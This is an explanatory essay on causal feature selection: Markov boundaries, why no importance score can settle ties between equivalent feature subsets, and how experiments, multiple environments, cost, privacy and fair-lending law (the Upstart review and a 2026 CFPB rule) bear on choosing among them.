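Whether a feature stays predictive in a new setting depends partly on its causal relationship to the target. The target has a single Markov boundary if the causal relationships form a graph without loops, no hidden variable affects two measured variables, and every conditional independence in the data follows from the structure of the graph (an assumption called faithfulness). The boundary then consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

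The boundary does not show which features have which of these roles, but the roles matter when someone intervenes. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) recommends predicting from direct causes alone. If the data include all the direct causes, their relationship to the target stays the same under any intervention on the features, whereas intervening on an effect can make it useless as a predictor.

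Suppose a cause X has variance 1, the target is T = X + e, where e has variance 1, and an effect is Y = T + u, where u has variance 0.25. The best prediction from X alone is X, which explains 50% of the variance of T. The best prediction from X and Y is 0.2X + 0.8Y, which explains 90%. If someone then sets Y at random, with the same mean and variance as before, the squared error of the model with both features rises from 0.2 to 3.08, which is worse than the error of 2 from always predicting the average. The error of the model with only X stays at 1. Restricting a model to causes therefore protects it against such interventions, but can make it much less accurate if they never happen.

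Low blood oxygen is an effect of pneumonia. The model that uses it worked in the second hospital but might fail in a third that gives patients oxygen before measuring their levels.

When there are several Markov boundaries, faithfulness fails, and the data may not show which features are candidates for direct causes. For example, if X1 causes X2, X2 causes T, and X1 and X2 are always equal, the data would look the same if X2 caused X1 and X1 caused T.

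### Why no formula can settle the tie

The 2017 impossibility theorem, which Wang and Wang published in *Causal inference in degenerate systems* (2020), makes this precise. As the earlier example of a feature and its copy showed, a score that depends only on the joint distribution cannot change smoothly with that distribution while also being zero for any feature outside a unique Markov boundary and clearly positive for any feature inside one. The same conflict arises for any feature X that is in one boundary, M1, but not in another, M2. Adding a little noise to the features outside M1 makes M1 the only boundary, so X must score clearly above zero. Adding it to the features outside M2 instead makes M2 the only boundary, so X must score zero. A smooth score cannot differ that much between two distributions that are both so close to the original.

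A score can satisfy any two of the three conditions if the analyst gives up the other. For example, a feature can be scored by how much information it adds about the target beyond what all the other features provide. This score changes smoothly, and when the boundary is unique, it is zero for every feature outside it. But it is also zero for every replaceable feature, even one that causes the target.

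The theorem does not apply to someone with outside knowledge. An analyst who already knows that X1 affects T only through X2 can ignore X1 and measure the influence of X2. Wang and Wang suggest that everyone else report the features that belong to some but not all boundaries as "potential causes". That is sensible as long as readers remember that some of these features may be effects of the target instead.

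### What experiments and other environments add

An experiment can distinguish between the subsets because it creates cases that the original data lack. If a researcher changes X1 while holding X2 fixed, the two are no longer equal. The target will change if it depends directly on X1, but not if it depends only on X2.

Khanzadeh and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They list the causal models that fit the data, choose an intervention on which at least two of them disagree, carry it out, and discard the models that predicted the wrong result. They stop when no permitted intervention can distinguish the remaining models. For the digit networks, this took an average of 13.6 edits per image.

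If each experiment has a yes-or-no result, distinguishing 1,024 candidates takes at least ten experiments in the worst case. The procedure's guarantee holds only if the true model is on the initial list. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, the procedure could certify a wrong answer without warning. Twenty further random interventions exposed 69% of these wrong certificates, so the other 31% would still have passed.

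Data from several environments are often easier to get than experimental data. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that look for a subset whose relationship to the target is the same in every environment. In the first hospital, 160 of the 220 patients with a portable X-ray have pneumonia, or 73%. In the second, 60 of 300 do, or 20%, so these methods would reject the portable X-ray. They would accept low blood oxygen, because 73% of patients who have it have pneumonia in both hospitals, although it is an effect of pneumonia and not a cause. Comparing two environments can reveal an unstable feature only if they differ in whatever makes it unstable. Both hospitals measure blood oxygen in the same way, so comparing them can't show whether a different way of measuring it would change its relationship to pneumonia.

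Hidden causes are a further difficulty. UNIVERSE widens the range of a feature's importance to allow for them, but it does not identify causes.

### Choosing among subsets that still tie

If several subsets remain equally accurate in the settings where people will use them, accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. Cost is then an obvious criterion, and an exact solver can include it as a constraint.

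Missing inputs can matter more than small differences in accuracy. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time but needs a blood test that 15% of patients lack. If a fallback guess for those patients is right 80% of the time, overall accuracy is 88.5%. A subset that gives 89% accuracy from measurements every patient has would be better.

Privacy is another reason to prefer one subset, since a hospital doesn't need to collect a sensitive feature if other features can replace it. But leaving that feature out does little to protect privacy if the chosen subset contains a near-copy of it.

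The choice can also affect groups that the law protects. US fair-lending law has traditionally included the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a lender may have to adopt a less discriminatory model if it reasonably meets the same business needs. The law firm Relman Colfax led an independent review of the online lender Upstart from 2020 to 2024, at the request of two advocacy groups. Its third report, in September 2022, described a less discriminatory model that would probably have been viable. Upstart had updated its model before the reviewers finished their analysis, so they recommended that it apply the same methods to the new one.

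Upstart and the reviewers never agreed on how to judge such an alternative. According to an announcement on Upstart's website, the company thought the reviewers' proposed model would reduce accuracy unacceptably. Upstart offered its own alternative, but the reviewers did not validate its claims. In its final report, published in March 2024, Relman Colfax argues that the comparison should allow for uncertainty about how well any model will perform. This is right, because a rule requiring exactly equal measured performance would reject many models that cannot be distinguished from the best on the available data. But an alternative could also pass because the test sample is too small to reveal a real loss in performance, so the parties would need to agree on a tolerance and a sample size beforehand. The dispute was about whole models, which need not differ in the features they use.

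The law has changed since then. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule on 22 April 2026 that removes disparate impact from its main regulation on equal access to credit, effective 21 July. Four organisations sued on 27 May to challenge the rule, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. One of them, BLDS, had worked on the Upstart review. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction to stop the rule from taking effect, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. If the rule survives, borrowers and regulators will no longer be able to argue for a less discriminatory model on the basis of disparate impact under this regulation.

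In a 2025 settlement with a student-loan company, Massachusetts alleged that the company's models used the default rates of applicants' colleges and that this led to worse outcomes for some racial groups, National Law Review reports.

### Several explanations: hypotheses or excuses?

Bach sees alternative subsets as a source of hypotheses. If several sets of physical quantities predict an experiment's outcome equally well, a scientist who knows only one of them may mistake it for the mechanism. Knowing them all lets the scientist design further experiments to distinguish them. This is a good argument when someone will do those experiments. But many subsets can reflect a single hypothesis. For example, hundreds of breast-cancer gene sets may predict survival mainly because they all track cell division.

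The opposing worry is that a long list lets an analyst pick whichever explanation is convenient. Suppose that, in the task with ten features and a copy of each, the analyst would rather not mention three features, no two of which are copies of each other. Of the 1,024 Markov boundaries, 128 omit all three. These boundaries predict as well as the others, so checking accuracy would not reveal the motive. A lender could truthfully say that its model does not use a controversial feature even though the model relies on a near-copy of it.

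This worry is justified, but it is a poor reason to report only one subset. An analyst who wants a convenient answer can search privately and publish the chosen subset as if it were the only one. Publishing the alternatives makes this harder, especially if the analyst also fixes the quality measure, the tolerance and the rule for breaking ties before searching. When the analyst has a stake in the answer, as a lender does, someone else should be able to repeat the search.
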